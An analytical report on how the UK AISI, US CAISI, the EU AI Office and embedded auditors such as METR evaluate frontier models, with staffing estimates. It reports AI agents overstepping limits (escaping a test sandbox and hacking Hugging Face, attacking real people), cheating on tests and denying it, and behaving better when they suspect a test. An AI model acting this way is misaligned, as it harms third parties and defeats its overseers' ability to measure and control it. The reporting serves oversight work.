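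AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, after limiting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The Zero Energy test ran with the internet off. Its setup error shows that AISI still makes configuration mistakes, but this one stayed inside the simulation.

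### Findings about behaviour and persuasion

AISI also studied the July incident to find out whether Mythos 5 had believed its targets were part of the exercise. Researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They repeatedly rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Sometimes it agreed the attack would be harmful and went ahead anyway.

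This is one of AISI's most useful results because it suggests that better labelling of tests wouldn't solve the problem. The experiment began after the model had already chosen to attack, so it doesn't show how often a model would do so.

In September, AISI measured how often GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that others rely on, when nobody had asked for one. The tests ran entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The Next Web reported that the model did so in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published the result more than three weeks after OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks, although OpenAI may have seen the result earlier.

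In July AISI had also checked whether models cheated in cyber tests, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut to the answer. All five models it examined cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). A high score may therefore mean that a model is good at hacking or at finding shortcuts, and AISI's staff have to read the records to find out which.

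AISI's work on persuasion is less well known. Its study of political conversations with chatbots, published in *Science* in December 2025, had nearly 77,000 participants. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues, a team from AISI and Oxford, reported that AI systems beat champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than questionnaire answers because people have to give something up. However, volunteers in an experiment have already agreed to listen, which voters and donors usually haven't.

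### Who acted on AISI's findings

AISI's work has most clearly affected the advice that Britain gives its own organisations. On the day of the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told them to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He also used AISI's estimate of the open-weight gap to predict that anyone would be able to download models with similar abilities during 2027. If the gap stays at four to six months, such models could be available by March 2027, counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026.

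Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Haigh acknowledged none of the advice was new. AISI added a reason to follow it quickly. It is not known whether companies did, and many have ignored the same advice for years.

In October the British government also extended two pilots that had used AI to find and help fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its computer systems, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency. AISI can't take all the credit, because ministers would probably have wanted this anyway after a summer of AI hacking incidents. The persuasion studies don't seem to have led to any similar response. The NCSC has an obvious duty to act on hacking results, but no British agency has such a clear duty to act on evidence that chatbots are good at changing people's minds.

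The evidence that developers act on AISI's findings is older and mostly comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had changed its defences after government researchers got around them. That year AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, meeting the company roughly every week and using specially configured versions of its products, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account. That much contact suggests OpenAI found the testing useful, though companies also have an interest in appearing cooperative.

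Anthropic studied the July transcripts as well. It said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, a claim outsiders can't check. It agreed that the failure reflected wider problems with how the model behaves in tests. It doesn't seem to have said whether it changed Mythos 5 as a result.

### CAISI: good work that few people can see

In July 2026 Transformer wrote that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Even if Transformer read the documents correctly, CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that they don't list or don't credit to it. Developers choose which findings to publish and whom to credit, and CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, where a company couldn't publish secret results.

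In 2025 CAISI also found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker could take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This effect is as direct as any in AISI's public record, and CAISI achieved it with an appropriation of $10 million.

CAISI's most detailed public findings concern the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. When working as an agent, it was also about 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions. The comparison probably favoured the American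 side somewhat, because testers downloaded and ran DeepSeek's models themselves, without the extra filters that a company can add to its own service. The conclusion also suited the administration, which had told the center to look for faults in adversaries' systems.

The record is thin after June 2026, when the administration stopped the center from publishing assessments. In July, however, AISI's website published results from the two bodies' joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. The halt may not have covered joint work, or officials may not have objected to a result favorable to American companies.

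The center's findings on Mythos and Fable are still secret and seem to have had little influence on officials. The center may have found exactly what the officials needed to know, or it may have missed something important.

### The AI Office: letters and no public findings

By early December 2026 the AI Office had used its new enforcement powers for four months. It had sent its information requests and begun to review the replies. The Commission doesn't seem to have announced a fine, an order to change a model or the results of any test it had forced a developer to allow.

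Four months is a short time for a regulator, since EU competition cases often take years. The office may also have had effects that don't show up as findings. Most leading developers signed its code of practice before they faced any penalty. A company that has to describe its security to the office may also improve it first, though nobody has shown that one did. The office's public testing experience still consists mainly of joint exercises with other countries.

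### How much of this did money buy?

AISI's record suggests that an institute with about 200 staff and £60 million a year can produce findings that developers and security agencies use, within weeks of getting a model. It is less clear how much of its lead over CAISI comes from money, because AISI can also hire foreigners and publish, and has had steadier leadership. With three times its budget but the same restrictions, CAISI might still look unproductive from outside.

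AISI doesn't seem to have caused any developer to cancel or delay a release. Its findings have led to fixes and warnings, which may be all that a body without legal powers can expect. Its private reports to developers may have had larger effects, but neither AISI nor the developers publish a list of the problems reported, the fixes made and the recommendations ignored.

Missed dangers are even harder to count. After the July incident, AISI searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Such a search can find agents that left their tests but not abilities that the tests never brought out. Missed dangers are a particular worry in biology. AISI reported in October that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further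 training could undo it. It publishes far less about whether the leading chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon.

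## How other regulators obtain expertise, and private auditors for AI

Regulators in other technical industries also supervise companies that know more than they do and pay better. Drug regulators charge the industry fees, nuclear regulators post inspectors at the plants, aviation regulators let manufacturers' engineers do some of the checking, and bank supervisors can pay more than normal civil service rates. Each method has helped but has also failed at least once in a way that matters for AI. Since September 2026, the American AI companies have offered governments private auditors as a possible alternative to hiring more staff.

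### Fees from drug companies and online platforms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, has charged drug companies for its reviews since 1992. The fee for an application with clinical data was almost $4.7 million in fiscal 2026, and industry fees pay for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. In return, the FDA aims to meet deadlines for its reviews. It used the money to hire more reviewers, and the median time to approve a standard new drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

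Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its deadlines with the industry before each renewal, so the companies have a say in how their regulator works. For the first ten years, the agency could spend the fees only on reviews before approval, not on looking for side effects once a drug was on sale. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

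None of the three AI bodies appears to charge developers for testing or supervising frontier models. AISI and CAISI could hardly start charging without a new law, because a company that objected to the fee could stop cooperating. The fee wouldn't have to be large. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would owe $10 million, as much as Congress gives CAISI in a year. The FDA's experience suggests that the law should let the body spend the money on any of its work and shouldn't tie the funding to quick results.

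The EU already charges a similar fee under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for their own supervision, up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide annual profit. The first round raised about €45 million. Because the limit depends on profit, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing and the profitable ones cover its share. This formula would work badly for AI, since a developer that spent all its income on computers would owe nothing. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions against them because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act.

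### 200 staff for platforms

The fee gives the Commission's platform enforcement team a source of money that the AI Office lacks. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (December 2024), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, pointed out that Commissioner Virkkunen had promised the platform team 200 staff by the end of 2025. The AI Office had about 85 staff when he wrote, and only about 30 of them worked on the AI Act.

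Voss wanted the compliance and safety units to have more than 200 staff combined by the same date. By July 2026 they had 72. It is unclear whether the platform team reached its target, but if it did, it has about eight people for each of the roughly 25 services it supervises. The AI Office's two units have about two people for each company that received the office's August information requests.

A model is harder to examine than a platform's complaints procedure, so the AI Office arguably needs more people per company. EU salaries and citizenship rules can't have caused the difference in staffing, because they apply to both teams. The platform law came into force earlier and has its own income, and both probably contributed to the difference.

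### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, and it expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has long assigned at least two inspectors to each site. They live nearby, can go almost anywhere in the plant and work there every day. The NRC moves them after at most seven years to stop them from getting too close to the company.

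Resident inspectors did not prevent a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. The damage had built up over years while inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC had suspected a problem and wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner keep the plant running until February 2002. Its inspector general concluded that the wish to limit the owner's costs had played a large part in that decision.

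No government AI body appears to have resident inspectors at a developer. They would be especially useful for AI because much of the risk now arises before release, during training and internal use. An official who sat in on the weekly safety meeting might have heard about the summer's runaway agents before the press did. The Davis-Besse case suggests that inspectors would also need colleagues at headquarters who were willing to stop a training run despite complaints about the cost.

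### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't employ enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

The 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down when a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. House investigators later reported a 2016 Boeing survey of employees authorised to act for the FAA, in which 39 percent of those who answered had perceived undue pressure. Congress tightened the system in 2020 and gave the FAA more control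 over who could act for it.

AI regulation already relies on company engineers far more than aviation regulation does. Developers run most of the tests on their own models, and under the AI Act they assess their own risks before the AI Office looks at the results. Boeing's authorised employees had a legal duty to the FAA, which could withdraw their authority, but an OpenAI researcher who tests an OpenAI model has no such duty to CAISI. The FAA also had the final power to certify the 737 MAX, and no American agency has that power over AI models.

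### What higher pay buys

Congress exempted the main financial regulators from the normal federal pay scales so that they could compete with banks and law firms for staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises stock markets, can pay experienced staff more than $250,000, while CAISI can pay at most about $197,000. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also sets its own salaries.

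The Fed supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. According to the Fed's review, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors at the time, about three times the average for similar banks. Higher pay had given the Fed supervisors who found many of the problems, but they hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

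AISI has a similar exemption, but CAISI and the AI Office don't. H.R. 9363 would loosen the hiring rules for a few of CAISI's experts.

### The companies invite auditors in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's, instead of testing a finished model from outside.

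Later that month the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to bring in outside auditors as well. The accord has four layers, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company sets up controls on its models, has an internal team check them, works with an external auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a method.

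The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, ABC News reported. The text does not specify who may be an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai's firm sells audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her reading of the text is correct.

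### What the auditors can see

Anthropic went first, giving six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, offices, company computers and access to internal systems in mid-October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who can report their conclusions. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

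Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators three levels of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the next level get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may publicly dispute. METR has the highest level, with similar publishing rights and much wider access. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits.

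OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their jobs. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internal calculations during training.

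Most of these assessors have less access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that unplanned conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

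| Auditor and developer | Team and period | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | No customer data, privileged documents or model design; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Pre-approved employees; redactions of confidential information |
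| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI approves team and access; no published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Period unclear | First assessment covers one training run |

### The case for auditors

The auditors' most obvious advantage is speed. METR had people inside Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's pledge, while the AI Office's safety unit waited 18 months for a permanent head. A non-profit can hire without government pay and citizenship rules, and it doesn't need a legislature to approve its budget. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026, half of CAISI's annual appropriation.

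Auditors can specialise more than a small public body can. Goodfire, for example, works full time on looking for deception in a model's internal calculations. Few civil servants know how to do this, and a government that hired people who do would struggle to keep them busy with that alone.

Some auditors are also willing to contradict the companies they review. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had shared confidential material for the review, and it gave METR inside access again despite the criticism.

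METR's study of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models is the best example so far of what access can produce. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held some 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth before then.

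The index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR added other developers' models to the comparison, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR settled on about double the earlier rate and wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. This is a rough estimate of something a government would badly want to know, and no public body seems to have published one.

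### The case against

The developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same weakness. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid Enron's debts.

The leading AI evaluators avoid part of this problem by refusing payment from developers, but they accept free use of the developers' models and computing power. METR is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot. Donations may not be enough to cover every developer and model, and commercial firms will presumably want fees. In a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet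 safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the missing piece was a viable business model.

Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compared the arrangement to contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an audit.

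Developers also control what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could publish their conclusions and explain that redactions affected them, but readers can't check the reasoning. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. His second reason is serious because, if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it would increase the danger METR was trying to measure.

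Evaluators are also short of time and staff. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated with a total of six days at the company, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI. The three had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one of them described as often wrong or overconfident. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs found the comparison unflattering, writing that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab",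 whereas banks get whole teams with decades of practice behind them.

Employees may be afraid to help outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, CNBC reported. Even if the company is right, other staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. A government inspector could offer them legal protection, which a non-profit can't.

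### State laws and a federal licence

Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers, so audits there aren't purely voluntary. In California, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a public register of AI auditors in a 2025 bill, AB 1405. The bill would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would let members of the public report misconduct. The register would make bad auditors easier to trace, but enrolment wouldn't prove that an auditor is competent.

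The draft Great American AI Act goes further by having CAISI license the auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Licensing could fill the gap Desai found in the White House accord, because CAISI would have to define competence and independence before issuing a licence. It would also give CAISI its first real leverage, since the center could presumably withdraw a careless auditor's licence, and the developer would then need a new auditor.

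Developers could ignore their auditors' recommendations under the draft, so the main pressure on them would come from customers, investors and insurers who read the reports. That pressure would depend on the reports being public and reasonably complete. The draft's three-year suspension of state laws on AI development could also remove Illinois's requirement before the federal system was ready. According to Transformer, Congress might return to the licensing section after the November 2026 elections.

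### Judging an audit

A government that relies on auditors still needs experts, though fewer than one that runs every test itself. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors select some of an accounting firm's audits and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. An AI equivalent would need people who can read the transcripts of an agent's actions, repeat some of the tests, and notice when an auditor has asked the wrong question. Two such specialists for each of the six companies that signed the accord would make a team of 12, which CAISI could probably afford even now.

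Auditors can't replace the state's own weapons experts, though, or decide for the public how much risk is acceptable.

Officials could see audit findings that are withheld from the public. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms don't mention any government. A security agency that already protects military secrets could also protect Anthropic's training methods. CAISI could only request an unredacted audit. The AI Office could probably demand one from any provider on the EU market, but it would need staff able to understand it.

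## Whether any government can oversee frontier models

A sceptic could argue from the bodies' means and results that no government oversees frontier models. The argument goes like this:

1. To oversee a model, a government must know what it can do, judge whether that is acceptable, and be able to have it changed or stopped.
2. Each of these takes a minimum of staff, computing power, access and legal authority.
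3. No government body has enough of all four.
4. Therefore no government now oversees frontier models.

This definition of oversight is demanding but fair, because a government that knew a model was dangerous but couldn't stop its release would not be overseeing it, even if its research was good.

Overseeing frontier models takes legal authority, specialists, computers and access to the models, but not every part of the work needs all four. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable with an export order, which took legal authority but hardly any testers or computers. Judging a model takes a few people who understand the test results and a politician willing to take responsibility for the decision. Finding out what a model can do is the only part that takes many specialists, many computers and extensive access.

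The sceptic also treats the limits of single bodies as the limits of a whole government, which has many bodies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre changed its advice to companies on the day AISI published its Zero Energy result, although neither of them has all four means. In Washington, the testers and the export officials worked for the same department, but the testers seem to have had little say. The sceptic therefore also needs to show that governments don't combine what their offices know and can do. The evidence so far supports that claim for the United States.

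Nobody can tell whether 38 people are enough for the AI Office's safety unit without some idea of the work it has to do.

### How many evaluators the work would take

A government can roughly estimate how many evaluators it needs by multiplying the number of developers, the major releases each makes per year, the risk areas to test and the person-weeks each evaluation takes, then dividing by 44, a reasonable number of working weeks in a year.

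**Developers.** Six is an assumption. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and one Chinese company.

Between April and the end of September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5. In roughly the same period, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Sol together with GPT-6 Luna. Each company therefore had at least four launches in about six months, or eight a year. The estimate uses an average of six a year per developer, on the guess that the other developers release major models less often.

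According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, the Commission has singled out four serious threats: loss of control, cyber-attacks, mass manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks.

**Person-weeks** are the weakest input, because the bodies don't publish them. METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took about 27.5 person-weeks (two and a half people for 11 weeks) for one question about one company. A routine evaluation that reuses existing tests should take less. The estimate assumes 12 person-weeks (three people for four weeks), which just fits the 30 days that the American executive order allows.

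Testing six releases a year from each of six developers in four risk areas would take 144 evaluations. At 12 person-weeks each, they would take 1,728 person-weeks a year, or about 39 evaluators. A body also needs managers, lawyers, security staff and people who deal with the companies. Technical staff make up about half of AISI's roughly 200 people, so at the same ratio a body with 39 evaluators would have about 79 staff.

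| Case | Developers | Releases each | Risk areas | Person-weeks | Evaluators | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rerunning old tests | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 26 |
| Two leading developers only | 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Middle case | 6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 39 | 79 |
| Four more developers | 10 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 65 | 131 |
| Each evaluation as long as METR's study | 6 | 6 | 4 | 27.5 | 90 | 180 |

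Doubling any input doubles the estimated number of evaluators, so the least certain input, the number of person-weeks, matters most. Varying it alone changes the estimate from 13 to 90.

The estimate is probably too low for two reasons. It leaves out the time needed to build new tests, and AISI spent five months on Zero Energy alone. It is also based on work spread evenly over the year, but developers don't space their releases evenly. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. Testing all three in four risk areas within 30 days would have occupied about 34 evaluators full time, without counting other companies' models.

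### The staff they have and the staff others want

The AI Office's AI safety unit has 38 people, more than 20 of them with technical backgrounds. Those technical staff make up about half the evaluators needed in the middle case, and they have other duties. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the AI Office as a whole. AISI's 100 or so technical staff could easily cover the middle case and might manage the most thorough one, if they gave up their research. CAISI's whole staff is probably smaller than the middle case requires.

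The best-known target for the EU is 160 staff by 2030. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, traces it to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which wanted at least that many people supervising general-purpose models. The Czech site AI Founders, in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), attributes it to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. Both could be right if the letter repeated the report's figure. Dagens PS reported a similar estimate from Touzet of SaferAI, that the work would probably take more than 150 people.

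Axel Voss's figure of at least 200 covers both the compliance and safety units, so the fair comparison is with the 72 people now in them. The figure of 160 should be compared with a number between 38 and 72.

Both targets are close to the 180 staff in the most thorough case. They are reasonable if the EU wants to test every major model in depth itself, but more than it needs if it mostly wants to check what companies submit. AI Founders expects systematic enforcement to become possible at about 80 staff, which matches the middle case, though it gives no calculation.

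A rich government could afford any of these numbers. AISI's planned £60 million a year is about £300,000 per employee, including computers and outside contracts. At that rate, a body of 79 would cost about £24 million, or $32 million. That is more than three times CAISI's appropriation and well above the $20 million in H.R. 9363, but less than a third of what Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need. Governments that lack the staff have mostly decided not to pay for them or, in the EU's case, made them hard to hire.

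### Watching only a few developers

Most of the danger may come from two or three companies, in which case a small team could be enough. Touzet told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. By the figures above, covering two developers would take 17 evaluators, which the safety unit could almost provide today.

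The summer's incidents involved more than two companies. At a meeting of the EU's scientific panel on 9 October, Virkkunen mentioned cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Developers behind the leaders also catch up quickly. AISI found recent Chinese open-weight models only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A small office can reasonably put the leading developers first, as long as somebody tests the other models when they come out, which anyone can do without permission if the models are open-weight.

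A team with 20 technical people also has to leave out some risks. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against spending all enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control because those make headlines. Touzet wants to start with cyber risks, but adds that the lack of a visible "warning shot" is no reason to ignore biological ones. The two mostly agree, but a team this small would find either position hard to follow.

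### Checking the companies' own tests

Developers already run far more tests than any government could, and a supervisor can check their results for mistakes. The AI Act largely takes this approach. METR showed that such checking is possible when it found that Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 didn't adequately support its conclusion.

The supervisor sees only what the company chose to measure, which is a weakness. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, signatories including two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the law's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself.

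Companies also miss incidents in their own testing. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported. Even an honest safety report written before that review would have omitted them. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

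Combining the two methods would take much less staff time than full testing. A supervisor could repeat one evaluation in four, without telling the company which, and only review the rest. In the middle case, 36 full evaluations at 12 person-weeks each and 108 reviews at 4 would take 864 person-weeks a year, or about 20 evaluators. The safety unit has about that many technical staff, but they would have to drop all their other work. Random checks would also give companies a reason to report accurately, because they couldn't predict which results the supervisor would try to reproduce.

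### Borrowing from the security agencies

Governments also employ thousands of people who understand hacking and weapons but don't appear in any safety body's headcount. Under the American executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models need early review. In Britain, AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre.

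Security agencies can help AI safety bodies with some risks more than others. They know a lot about cyber-attacks and weapons but have less reason to study whether a model deceives its operators or manipulates voters. They also work in secret, so outsiders can't check their conclusions. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking skills may be a poor judge of whether the model should have them. The EU has the least access to this kind of help, because intelligence services and weapons laboratories belong to its member states.

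Newer security and law enforcement groups mostly add lawyers. The US Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it will coordinate investigations and set priorities, focusing mainly on foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. None of its six tasks involves testing a model.

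### Letting AI do the testing

AI could reduce the person-weeks each evaluation takes, which would help more than any other change. If automated agents halved the time per evaluation, the middle case would need about 20 evaluators. GPT-6.2 Astra already completes Zero Energy without human help, and its successful runs typically cost $168 each. Models can also mark answers and summarise long records.

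Automation works best when a good test already exists, and good tests are running short. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure the models that work longest on their own. AISI has the same problem with its hacking tasks, because the newest models complete nearly all of them. Repeating an easy test with automated agents only confirms that it is too easy. Designing a harder one takes people and time, and usually some guesswork about what next year's models will do, which AISI got wrong with Zero Energy.

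Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Suppose a model would attack outside targets in 30 percent of runs when it believed the situation was real, and in 2 percent when it suspected a test. If it suspected a test four times out of five, testers would measure a rate of 7.6 percent (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2). More runs would make that measurement more precise, but it would still be about a quarter of the 30 percent rate the model would show when it believed the situation was real.

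Testers can look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, but this may get harder. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, evaluators will need better methods as well as more runs.

Automated reviewers also make mistakes, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. A supervisor could use them to decide which records a person should read, but it would be unwise to let them reach the conclusion.

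### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is the hardest case for all these schemes because it happened inside a company, during one of its own tests. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in a sealed environment. Hardwareluxx dates the start of the attack to 9 July, when an agent reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw in a package-cache proxy, a server that supplies software to the test machines. The agents then broke into the systems that run Hugging Face.

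*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on their own evaluation. ECO reported that more than 700 agents took part, and Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Other customers' models and data were unaffected.

No government was testing the models in that environment. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their incidents by 31 July, according to The Financial Express. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

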